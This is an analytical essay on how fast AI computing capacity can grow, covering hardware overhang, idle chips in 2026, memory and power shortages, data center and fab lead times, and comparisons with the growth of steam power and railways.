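The idea that copying would make growth abrupt is older than today's AI. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considered "uploads", working software copies of particular human brains. Once one upload could do a job, its owner could make as many copies as there were computers to run them. The workforce could then grow far faster than any human population, and wages would fall towards the cost of the hardware. But the number of uploads could grow only as fast as somebody produced that hardware.

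Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg removed that restriction for one case in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). Human-level AI needs both sufficient hardware and the right software, and they asked which would come last. If hardware comes last, the first human-level systems will barely run on the most expensive computers, and their numbers will grow as computers get cheaper. If software comes last, cheap and powerful computers will already be everywhere, and a huge number of copies could be running almost immediately. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the term "hardware overhang" for this stock of computers already available when the software arrives.

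One objection is that an overhang requires spare hardware. If every AI chip is already in use, a new model can run only by replacing an old one, and running more copies in total requires new chips. Lead times for chips and data centers would then limit the number of copies, much as the shortage of skilled makers once limited the number of engines.

But this reply leaves two ways a sudden change could happen. Shulman and Sandberg's hardware-limited case assumed that the first human-level system would use up most of a very expensive computer. With present methods, however, training takes so much more computation than running a model that any developer able to train one also has the hardware to run perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies. To run them all, the developer would have to stop training its next model, but it could choose to do that without building more hardware.

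Full use of the chips also limits only the number of copies. Suppose a developer is running a million copies of a model that can do a tenth of some profession's tasks, and then finishes a model of the same size that can do half of them. Within a day or so, it could replace every copy with the better model. The amount of useful work could increase sharply without any new chips, and the increase would be larger if successive models differed more in ability. So the reply works well against a sudden increase in the number of copies, but much less well against a sudden increase in ability.

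### Was any hardware idle in 2026?

Before the current boom there was an overhang, mostly in factories. According to Second Thoughts, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, mainly for video games. Chip factories can switch designs fairly easily, so they could start making AI chips without a new industry having to be built first. Second Thoughts estimates that AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That would mean growth of about fivefold a year, well above the rates that Epoch finds for recent years, so the estimate may be too high. Either way, the AI boom was faster partly because it could use physical capital that others had already built for a different purpose.

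To see whether the new chips had any capacity to spare by 2026, Epoch AI compared its supply estimate of 0.5 to 20 billion tokens a second (for racks that make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power) with possible demand of 0.2 to 4 billion. Epoch calculated demand by assuming that the 47% or so of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily all used it at one of two rates taken from the heaviest users. The first rate came from Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. The second came from Apple, where some engineers could reportedly spend $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6.

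On those figures, supply was ample for short requests but probably insufficient for the longest. Epoch expects the balance to get worse because its indicators of demand were growing about tenfold a year, while supply was growing 3.4-fold. For 25,000-token requests, demand would overtake supply between five months and a little over three years after the starting date. The range is this wide because the higher estimate of demand is based on Apple's allowance, which is about 25 times what Meta's employees used per head. Most engineers may never want that much.

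Companies' behavior is better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas during peak hours and gave them incentives to use its models at other times. A company that could serve everyone by copying a file would have no reason to do this. The policy also suggests that some chips had spare capacity outside peak hours, so "fully used" was true only for part of the day. Developers' own staff compete with customers for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the coding-agent use of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. No hardware supply grows that fast, so this rate cannot last long.

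Anthropic's figure for September 2026 was about 30,000 agents running at once on one of its internal platforms. The hardware of the illustrative training run could support about 20 times as many with 25,000-token inputs. Anthropic's figure leaves out its customers, its training runs and whatever ran elsewhere in the company, so it doesn't show that the rest of its chips were idle. It does show that a developer can put far fewer agents to work on a given task than its hardware could in theory run.

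Leading developers could also take over capacity from others. In another analysis, Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to the companies developing frontier models. If a new model were valuable enough, its developer could outbid other users and at least double its own capacity without anyone building anything. It could do so only once, though, and the chips' owners would want a high price.

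### Why capacity for agents grew faster than compute

Growth in the arithmetic speed of AI chips understates growth in the capacity to run copies of a model. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with the total a year earlier. Their capacity for running agents rose 4.6-fold, doubling in about five and a half months, while their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic rose 2.6-fold, doubling in just under nine months.

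The difference arises because long agent sessions depend on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. The larger figure uses an index that includes all three, which Li (2026) introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. According to the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens in the cache and about 1,000 new ones. With that much cached text, the chip spends much of its time moving data, so a chip with more and faster memory can run many more copies even if its arithmetic is only somewhat faster. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, accounted for 50% of the combined peak arithmetic speed of the world's AI chips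 but 73% of their capacity for agents.

So the extra growth came entirely from better machines, which somebody had to manufacture and install, and not from copying. A given amount of building therefore added more capacity than the machines' arithmetic performance suggests, at least for this kind of work. For short requests, which are limited by arithmetic, growth was presumably closer to 2.6-fold.

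The 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 covers uncertainty about chip sales and the mix of hardware, but not about how well the software uses the chips. When Epoch tested a GB300 with a newer model, Kimi K3, the chip produced only about half the output that the index predicts. If all Blackwell chips fell short by half and older chips did not, growth in capacity for agents could be as low as about threefold, not far above the growth in arithmetic. If older chips fell equally short, the 4.6 figure would not change.

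Growth in capacity for agents is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and total capacity cannot keep growing 4.6-fold when the additions to it grow only 3.3-fold. The next generation of chips will also bring a smaller improvement. In Epoch's model, the improvement from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200 is about 2.2 times per chip.

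Even the full 4.6 is less than half of the tenfold yearly growth that Epoch saw in demand, but demand may not keep up that pace. Li and Bye calculate that if leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. The hardware shipped by then could bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at October 2026 prices, even with only a fifth of it serving paying customers. They therefore think a glut of agents is possible. Many chips would then stand idle because there wasn't enough work that the available models could do well, and there would be a real hardware overhang when the next much better model arrived.

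## How long chips, data centers and power supplies take to build

An AI chip passes through several factories before it can run a copy of a model. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print circuits onto wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers later cut into chips. TSMC, based in Taiwan, uses these machines in fabrication plants, or fabs, to make processors for Nvidia and others. Other companies make the memory, and packaging plants join it to the processor. Server makers then mount the chips in racks, and a data center cools and powers the racks.

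In September 2025, Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long an AI developer has to wait for different amounts of hardware.

| What the developer needs | Value of the hardware it wants | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| A very large data center and its power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
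| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | 2 |
| A new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 |

A developer that wanted $300 billion of hardware might need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, but TSMC made only 1 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Existing fabs could not fill that order, so the developer would have to wait for new ones to be built.

Renting chips takes almost no time because someone else has already done the building. Customers of Google's cloud service could book chips between six hours and three days ahead. This works for up to a few thousand chips, as long as the provider has some free. Anthropic's quotas suggest that providers often did not in 2026. Renting also doesn't increase the industry's total number of chips.

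Companies that buy tens of thousands of chips have to wait for delivery. Meta waited six months for 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and analysts reported waits of tens of weeks for H100s. A customer can pay to get chips sooner, but then someone else waits longer.

### Fabs and memory

The quickest way to make more chips is to put more machines into an existing fab. ASML takes 12 to 18 months to deliver its equipment. The fab then has to install it and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. Edelman and Ho put the total at about two years. Here too, one chipmaker can pay to get ahead of another, but the total supply of machines grows only when ASML and its suppliers expand.

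A new fab also needs a site, permits and a building. US fabs took about two and a half years to construct between 2010 and 2020. Permits and preparation can add years, and federal environmental reviews alone averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018. Edelman and Ho expected these reviews to matter less under the current government, and estimated that a new fab would take four to five years in all.

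TSMC has built some fabs faster than others. It broke ground on Fab 18 in Tainan, Taiwan, in January 2018 and was making its most advanced chips there in volume by mid-2020. Its first fab in Arizona took from 2021 to the end of 2024, and in 2023 the company blamed delays on a shortage of workers who could install its equipment. The Tainan fab is in an established science park, so TSMC could reuse local suppliers, utilities and experienced crews. In Arizona it had to find or train these, and more money would not have provided them immediately.

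Edelman and Ho's table has no row for memory, although memory was one of the tightest constraints of 2026. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies shared the HBM market in early 2026. SK Hynix of South Korea had 58% of revenue, and Samsung and Micron had 21% each.

In August 2026, SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said he expected the memory shortage to last through the end of 2030, according to CNA's *SK Hynix to start AI chip output in Indiana in 2029* (2026). In March, Chey Tae-won, who chairs the group that owns SK Hynix, had blamed the shortage on a lack of wafer capacity. He said that adding more takes at least four to five years and that supply will fall more than 20% short until 2030, according to TweakTown's *Sound the alarm, DRAM shortage and memory crisis could last until 2030* (2026).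 Edelman and Ho allow that much time for a new fab, but less than half as long for an upgrade. This suggests that memory makers had little room left in their existing buildings.

Both men have an interest in forecasting a long shortage, because they sell memory and customers who expect one will sign contracts at higher prices. But SK Hynix doesn't seem to be short of money. It repeated the forecast in October after a record quarter with revenue of $78.3 billion (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). In August its board had approved about $38 billion of investment through 2031, roughly half of that quarter's revenue. Either more money would not get fabs built much sooner, or the company is wary of building too many because memory makers have been through downturns before.

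A plant's lead time can depend heavily on where the count starts. SK Hynix's new plant in Indiana should start volume production in the third quarter of 2029, three years after the company broke ground in August 2026 and more than four and a half years after the US government finalised its grants in December 2024. The cleanroom, the dust-free hall where production takes place, should be ready in October 2028. The plant will not ease the shortage of wafers, because it is a packaging plant that will assemble HBM from wafers made in Korea, as 황 (2026) explains in *곽노정 "메모리 공급 부족 2030년까지⋯美 추가 투자도 열려 있어"*.

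### Data centers

Estimates of how long a data center takes to build differ mainly because they cover different parts of the job. *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* (Sims 2026) gives a typical build time of 12 to 18 months, while Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone. Epoch AI allows another 150 days after the roof is on for fitting out the interior, installing the racks and connecting the network. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years. These figures broadly fit Edelman and Ho's estimate of one to two years.

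It is less certain whether bigger sites take longer. Lead times rise with size in Edelman and Ho's table, but SynMax, which sells data on construction projects, found that bigger sites do not take longer to build. It also found that the median build is five months shorter than older planning models assume. SynMax starts counting when construction begins, so it would miss any extra delay a large site faces earlier, while the developer is looking for power. Builders can also put up several buildings at once, which may keep construction time from rising with size.

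The table below compares five large sites, using Epoch AI's capacity records and the power estimates in its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch works partly from satellite images and permits, and expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Site | First capacity on record (H100 equivalents) | Server power, November 2026 | Full server power |
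|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 in June 2025 | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (xAI) | 280,000 in October 2025 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 130,000 in September 2025 | 824 MW | 824 MW, reached in 2026 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 450,000 in April 2026 | below 824 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |
| Hyperion (Meta) | none yet | none | 1,632 MW in 2028 |

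Abilene is the best test of the row for very large data centers in Edelman and Ho's table, because it was the only one of the five sites that had reached full size. Construction began in 2024, and Epoch estimates that the last two of its eight buildings came online around November 1, 2026, though Oracle had confirmed only the first six. If Epoch is right, the site took between two and three years to build, which matches the table.

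Abilene also shows that first power can come long before full capacity. In September 2025 it had about an eighth of its final computing capacity, and the rest took another 13 months. Where's Your Ed At's *Where are all the data centers*, a newsletter piece critical of the AI industry, rightly complains that reporters call unfinished projects "operational" once some part of them is running. Forecasts for first power and full capacity can also be off by different amounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* predicted in November 2025 that Fairwater's first phase would start in March 2026 and that the whole site would be running by September 2027. The first phase was on record as running by mid-April, but Epoch now expects completion in the second quarter of 2028. Microsoft may also have enlarged its plans in the meantime.

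### Colossus and Hyperion

xAI built its first Colossus data center, in Memphis, in 122 days. According to the investment firm BOND, the count runs from the start of work on the site, which was a former Electrolux factory, so xAI did not have to put up a shell. It had also chosen to buy its own chips after trying to arrange the capacity through Oracle's cloud business. Since H100 deliveries took tens of weeks and 122 days is about 17 weeks, it had probably ordered many of them before work on the building began. At first it ran much of the site on portable gas turbines while the local utility prepared a larger connection. The 122 days therefore leave out three of the slowest parts of an ordinary project: the shell, the wait for chips and the wait for the grid.

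Meta is building its Hyperion data center on empty land in Louisiana, and the site needs new gas power plants. Edelman and Ho gave its completion date as late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now projects 2028, which would shorten the lead time to three to four years.

Much of the difference in build time between Colossus and Hyperion is due to size. Colossus opened with about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI allows 1.7 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site would need 170 megawatts. xAI therefore added about 1.4 megawatts of capacity per day. Epoch's records for Hyperion begin in December 2024. If Meta completes the site during 2028 and cooling adds 20% to the server power, Meta will have added between 1.3 and 1.8 megawatts per day. That is about as fast as xAI, on a site more than ten times the size.

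An existing building also helps only once, and a company that wants a gigawatt will rarely find a suitable one empty. For Colossus 2, xAI aimed to reach a gigawatt within 12 months, which Quartz (2026) called the fastest projected build at that scale. The site had no capacity at the end of February 2025. By April 2026 it had about 560,000 H100 equivalents, half of what Epoch expected by July, so it probably missed the target by several months. The build was still very fast, since the large sites Epoch tracked in January 2026 took from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

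### Electricity

Connecting a data center to the grid now usually takes longer than constructing the building. Electrical Contractor cites the property firm JLL as saying that US developers wait an average of four years from their first request until the utility can deliver the power. In 2022 the wait was 12 to 18 months. During the wait, the utility studies the new load, plans transmission upgrades, orders equipment, builds lines and substations, and gets regulators' approval. Developers can pay for the upgrades, and a 2025 Texas law makes them cover most of the cost, but they can't pay to skip the studies and approvals.

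Data centers can open within two years even when power takes four, because some developers asked for power long before they started building and others generate their own. Epoch's records also favour projects that already have a way to get power, since Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started and if it has a good chance of completion. A project that has spent three years waiting for a utility doesn't appear. The records are therefore good evidence of construction times, but they understate the full lead time from the decision to build.

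Most developers that generate their own power use natural gas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that gas is fairly cheap, can supply power all day, and uses plants that are fairly quick to build. In the past, the largest US power plants took two to six years to build. Edelman and Ho assumed two to three years because they expected AI companies to overcome some of the usual delays. An earlier Epoch AI study, from 2024, allowed three to five years for a rapid expansion of gas or solar power.

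Companies have good reason to pay extra to open data centers sooner. Epoch estimates that a large data center costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the hardware lasts five years, leaving a gigawatt of it idle wastes about $500 million a month. An expensive temporary power supply can therefore be worthwhile if it gets the chips running earlier.

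A data center with its own power plant can avoid the wait for a grid connection, but it may still have to wait for fuel. Project Jupiter in New Mexico, which Oracle will lease for OpenAI's use, will run on up to 2.45 gigawatts of gas-powered fuel cells. The pipeline's completion slipped by about six months, to February 2027, after the state's land office refused permits for it, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). In September 2026, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which would let it delay payments if the site missed its 2028 target for reasons outside its control. Oracle also insisted that the project was on schedule, according to Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026).

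### The Texas pause

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited all the projects waiting for power. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reports that large customers had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of it was for data centers. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, postponed a study of how much power it could give the first batch of applicants.

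Most of those applicants had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24 to take part in the study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections And The ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026). That is $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, and putting up the money did not protect them from the delay. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) says the order might not apply to sites that rely entirely on their own power, or to about 50 counties outside ERCOT's grid.

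In September, Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centers. Regulators started processing them again in mid-November, before ERCOT had published its audit (La Nación, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*). By then Abbott had lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who has pledged her own moratorium once she takes office in January (KEDT, *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*, 2026). The analytics firm Orennia estimates that the midterm elections put 191 gigawatts of planned data centers at new risk, with Ohio and Georgia heavily exposed as well as Texas (Wilden, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*, 2026).

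These totals overstate how much capacity the pause could remove. The chairman of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase Project*). Developers can also request power for the same project in several places, and Texas now makes them disclose duplicate requests within the state. Projects that already had approval could continue, and Epoch estimates that Abilene's last two buildings started up during the pause. A freeze on new approvals therefore reduces capacity mainly two or more years later, when the delayed sites would have opened.

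### What held back capacity in late 2026

Many data centers were also late for reasons unrelated to Texas. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate expected 30 to 50% of the year's projects to be delayed. In 2025, developers had delayed 26% of 110 projects and quietly changed the target dates of another 10%. A Financial Times investigation based on satellite images and permit records found that nearly 40% of the projects planned for 2026 were likely to be late, often by more than three months, according to InfoCom's *Οι καθυστερήσεις στα έργα data center απειλούν την ανάπτυξη της AI* (2026).

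Part of the shortfall was predictable. Sightline counted at least 16 gigawatts of US data center capacity due by the end of 2026, but only about 5 gigawatts were under construction. Typical builds take 12 to 18 months, so most of the rest could not have arrived on time even if every developer had found power and workers. Anyone who treats an announcement as the start of construction will therefore greatly overestimate how much capacity will be ready by a given date.

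The Financial Times also found that builders at sites linked to OpenAI could not find enough electricians and pipe fitters, and that competition for them raised labour costs by up to 30%. Higher pay can attract an electrician from another project, but that project then falls behind unless it can find a replacement. Higher pay also encourages more people to learn the trade, but training takes years. Edelman and Ho acknowledged that they had not counted the time needed to train workers.

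Some builders were finding it harder to raise money. 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, reports that by October 2026 at least 47 large US projects had been delayed or withdrawn, or had failed to win approval, and attributes the problems to financing as well as power and permits. An Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for a leading developer. Both can be true, because lenders may trust Anthropic and still refuse a company that has never built a data center. According to The Week's *Data centers*, first-time developers were building almost half of the US pipeline.

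The public evidence does not settle whether memory or power was the tighter constraint. Memory probably did more to limit the world's total AI computing capacity, while power was probably the more common cause of delay at individual US sites. Every advanced AI chip needs memory from one of three companies, but a developer that can't get a grid connection can move or generate its own power. Commentators quoted in The Week warned that AI companies could end up with chips and nowhere to run them. If that had already happened on a large scale, the companies would probably have cut their orders and the memory shortage would have eased, but SK Hynix still expected it to last.

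Removing either shortage would help less than its size suggests, because a chip needs memory, a building and electricity at the same time. Suppose that in one year factories make enough chips to use 12 gigawatts, builders finish data centers for 11, and utilities and on-site plants can supply 10. Only 10 gigawatts of chips will run. Doubling the power supply would raise this to only 11, a gain of 10%, because the data centers would be full. Hiring more electricians to finish data centers might raise it to 12. Going beyond 12 would require more memory, which by Chey's estimate takes at least four to five years.

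## Why long build times can go with fast growth

A new data center takes one to two years to build and a new fab four to five, but AI hardware has still grown much faster than steam engines or railways did. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. It grew about sixfold in 2023, after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In October 2026, Epoch AI also found some signs that growth had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not yet appear in Nvidia's sales figures for the quarter ending in July.

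The largest single sites have grown faster still. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for computing power at one data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The sites under construction at the time suggest that this growth will slow. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to hold the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100 equivalents and Hyperion to hold it in January 2028 with 3.7 million, a doubling about every ten months.

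The number of copies that can run depends on the total stock of chips in use, while quarterly sales measure only what is added to it. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, it was 40% of its current size a year ago, and chips sold since then make up the other 60%. British steam power grew at 5% a year, so the share added in the latest year was about 5%.

The real share has been a little higher. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so two thirds of it was less than a year old by the end of that year. The stock grew faster than sales because the 2023 surge started from so little hardware. By mid-2026 the stock's growth had slowed to 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth of sales.

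### Choosing a fair unit

The table below compares these rates with the British figures for steam and railways. The last row covers Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

| What grew | Period | Growth factor per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 1760–1907 | 1.05 | 13 years |
| Railway capital per worker | 1830–50 | 1.23 | 3.4 years |
| Railway capital per worker | 1850–70 | 1.06 | 12 years |
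| Computing power of all AI chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 | just under 9 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5 | 9 months |
| Computing power of the largest AI site | since August 2024 | 3.3 | 7 months |
| Server power of the largest AI site | since mid-2024 | 2.3 | 10 months |
| Money spent on AI chips per quarter | since 2024 | 1.7 | 16 months |
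| Capital spending of five cloud companies | 2023–26 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Measuring growth by computing power overstates how much people have built, because each new generation of chips is more powerful. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled. Watts, dollars and numbers of chips are better measures of construction.

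Two of Epoch's other figures imply how fast spending on chips is growing. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be growing 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7-fold a year. This is an average over several years, during which performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The result agrees with a separate Epoch AI estimate, based on company accounts, that the five cloud companies' capital spending grew by about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026.

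The right unit depends on the question. For the growth of useful capacity, computing power should be compared with horsepower, which measures what engines deliver. Money is better for comparing how fast people can build, and the figures for railway capital are already in money. Measured this way, AI hardware doubles in 16 months, while railway capital doubled in about 40 months. AI hardware still grows much faster, but the gap is much smaller than it would be if we compared computing power with horsepower.

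AI hardware started from very little in 2022, as the railways did in 1830, but by 2026 the base was much larger. According to Epoch AI, investment in computing infrastructure came to 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of that year. Britain's railway capital reached 30% of a year's GDP after 25 years of building, so net investment averaged a little over 1% of GDP a year. AI construction had therefore reached a similar share of GDP and was still growing by 70% a year.

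### Why a lead time delays growth without capping it

Suppose every data center takes two years to build, and builders start 10 in the first year, 25 in the second and 62 in the third. They finish 10 in the third year, 25 in the fourth and 62 in the fifth. Completions grow about 2.5-fold a year, as starts did, but two years later. If data centers took five years to build, completions would lag starts by five years but still grow at the same rate.

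The delay greatly reduces how much capacity exists on a given date. With a two-year lead time and 2.5-fold annual growth, the world has only 1/6.25, or 16%, of the capacity it would have if it could build everything instantly. But the growth rate stays the same as long as builders can keep increasing the number of projects they start.

This is possible only if a great deal is under construction at any time. Let g be the yearly growth factor and L the lead time in years. After L years the stock will be g^L times what it is today. Nothing that builders start from now on can be ready by then, so they must already have begun all the additional capacity:

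capacity under construction ÷ capacity installed = g^L − 1

| Lead time | Steam (g = 1.05) | Railways, 1830–50 (g = 1.23) | AI, in dollars (g = 1.7) | AI, in computing power (g = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.9 | 5.25 |
| 4 years | 0.22 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 38 |

With two-year projects, engine builders needed to have about a tenth as much engine capacity under construction as was already running. With the same build time, builders would need to have 5.25 times the existing AI computing capacity under construction to keep it growing 2.5-fold a year.

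Epoch's site records allow a rough test of the formula. In June 2026, the 50 sites with capacity figures had about 7.7 million H100 equivalents in operation and another 22 million planned by early 2028. The ratio of planned to operating capacity was therefore 2.8. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, that implies a lead time of about a year and a half, which matches the usual construction time for a data center. The match is partly luck, because Epoch looks for large new sites, which tend to be unfinished, so the ratio for the whole world is probably lower. On the other hand, the records did not yet have capacity figures for several big projects, and including them might raise the ratio.

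About two thirds of a data center's cost is computing hardware, which developers can order about six months before they need it. They have to pay two years ahead only for the building and its electrical equipment. Waiting to order the chips also lets them install a better generation than was on sale when construction began.

Fabs are a harder case. To match 2.5-fold annual growth with a four-year lead time, chipmakers would need to have 38 times their existing capacity under construction. Nobody has built on that scale. Much of the growth came instead from better chip designs and from fab space that previously served other products, but that space will run out. A fab with a four-year lead time had to be started in 2022 to be producing in 2026, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. The long memory shortage is probably due partly to this, since memory makers had no good reason in 2022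 to plan for the demand they now face.

### Building on forecasts

Fast growth with long lead times depends on people committing money before they know what demand will be. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the risk for AI developers, who reduce their margins if they buy too much capacity and have to turn customers away if they buy too little.

Forecasts of AI capital spending have been poor even over a few months. Wall Street's consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

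Rapid growth makes overbuilding less costly. If a company's demand doubles every nine months and it builds twice the capacity it needs, it will need all of it nine months later. Mine owners who had installed twice the steam power they needed, with demand growing at 5% a year, would have waited more than a decade to need it all. But if growth stops, fast-growing companies are much worse off, because they have several times their existing capacity on the way. They can cancel some of it, but mostly the parts they have not yet paid for.

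### When AI suddenly improves

Suppose a much better model comes out tomorrow, and developers respond by doubling the number of data centers they start. If each takes two years to build, capacity follows the old plan for those two years.

| Capacity (today = 1) | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, old plan | 2.5 | 6.25 | 15.6 |
| AI, with twice as many starts | 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 |
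| Steam at 5% a year, old plan | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Steam, with twice as many starts | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.21 |

For two years the new model has no effect on the amount of hardware. Capacity would still rise more than sixfold in that time, because of decisions other people made before the model existed. A steam engineer with an equally good invention in 1800 would have seen the total power of Britain's engines rise by a tenth over two years. Lead times therefore delay hardware's response to a sudden advance, but the amount of hardware can still grow quickly in the meantime.

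Something like this happened on a smaller scale in early 2026. Demand for coding agents rose so fast that Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. New data centers could not open in that time, and the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% this year. Anthropic then agreed to rent all of xAI's first Colossus data center, which has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025. The deal gave Anthropic capacity within months but did not increase the world's supply of chips.

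### If bigger projects take longer

So far the lead time has been a fixed number. In their essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho argue that it rises with the amount of hardware a developer wants, and that this will slow growth. They estimate that the lead time is almost nothing for $30 million of hardware and four or five years for $300 billion, which adds about a year for each of the four tenfold increases. They are less certain of this figure in their conclusion, where their main estimate is eight months per tenfold increase and they say four months is plausible.

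Their example is OpenAI, which they thought had a little over $15 billion of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. They thought the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Longer building times alone would not cause a five-year delay. At 2.2-fold growth a year, starts take 2.9 years to grow tenfold. If each tenfold increase also adds a year to building time, completions take 3.9 years to grow tenfold, or 1.8-fold growth a year. If it adds eight months, completions grow 1.9-fold a year, and if it adds four months, 2.0-fold. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes 1.8 tenfold increases, so even an added year for each would move the date back by less than two years, to around 2032.

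The rest of the delay comes from assuming that the extra waits add up across rounds of investment. Edelman and Ho justify this because they expect investors who are unsure of the returns to pay for a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide on the next, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once. Investors can't make each decision until the previous round of hardware is running and earning money. Bigger rounds take longer to build, so the evidence arrives later and the whole sequence slows down.

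This argument depends on the assumption that investors wait. Edelman and Ho mention ways to reduce the delay. Investors might use better benchmarks to judge what a model will be worth before anyone deploys it, and developers can apply for permits before the money is in place. Builders may finish faster, as xAI did with Colossus. The essay also concerns a developer's total compute, and Edelman and Ho thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two if developers moved compute from other uses into training.

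Another problem is that only some of the lead times in their estimates depend on the size of one developer's order. A customer can avoid the wait for a very large site by renting several medium-sized ones from different builders, as Anthropic has done. Splitting the order does not avoid the wait for a new fab, because all customers depend on the same few chipmakers. The fab's lead time applies once the whole industry has used up the capacity of existing plants.

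### GATE and the spending of 2026

GATE, an economic model that Epoch AI published in 2025, is at the opposite extreme. In GATE, spending on compute allows AI to automate more work, and the extra output pays for more compute. Edelman and Ho report that the optimal investment the model calculates is $25 trillion straight away, a result they call dubious. GATE does not explicitly represent the kind of delay they describe, where one stage of building or investing has to finish before the next can start.

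For comparison, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). GATE's figure is about 34 times as much. If all of GATE's figure went into data centers at Epoch's $44 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for nearly 570 gigawatts, while the world's AI hardware draws only tens of gigawatts today. Even fully confident investors could not have obtained enough turbines, memory chips and electricians for that within a year or two. GATE's figure is a useful estimate of how much people might want to spend if they were sure of the returns and could buy ready-made capacity, but it doesn't help much in estimating how fast the stock can grow.

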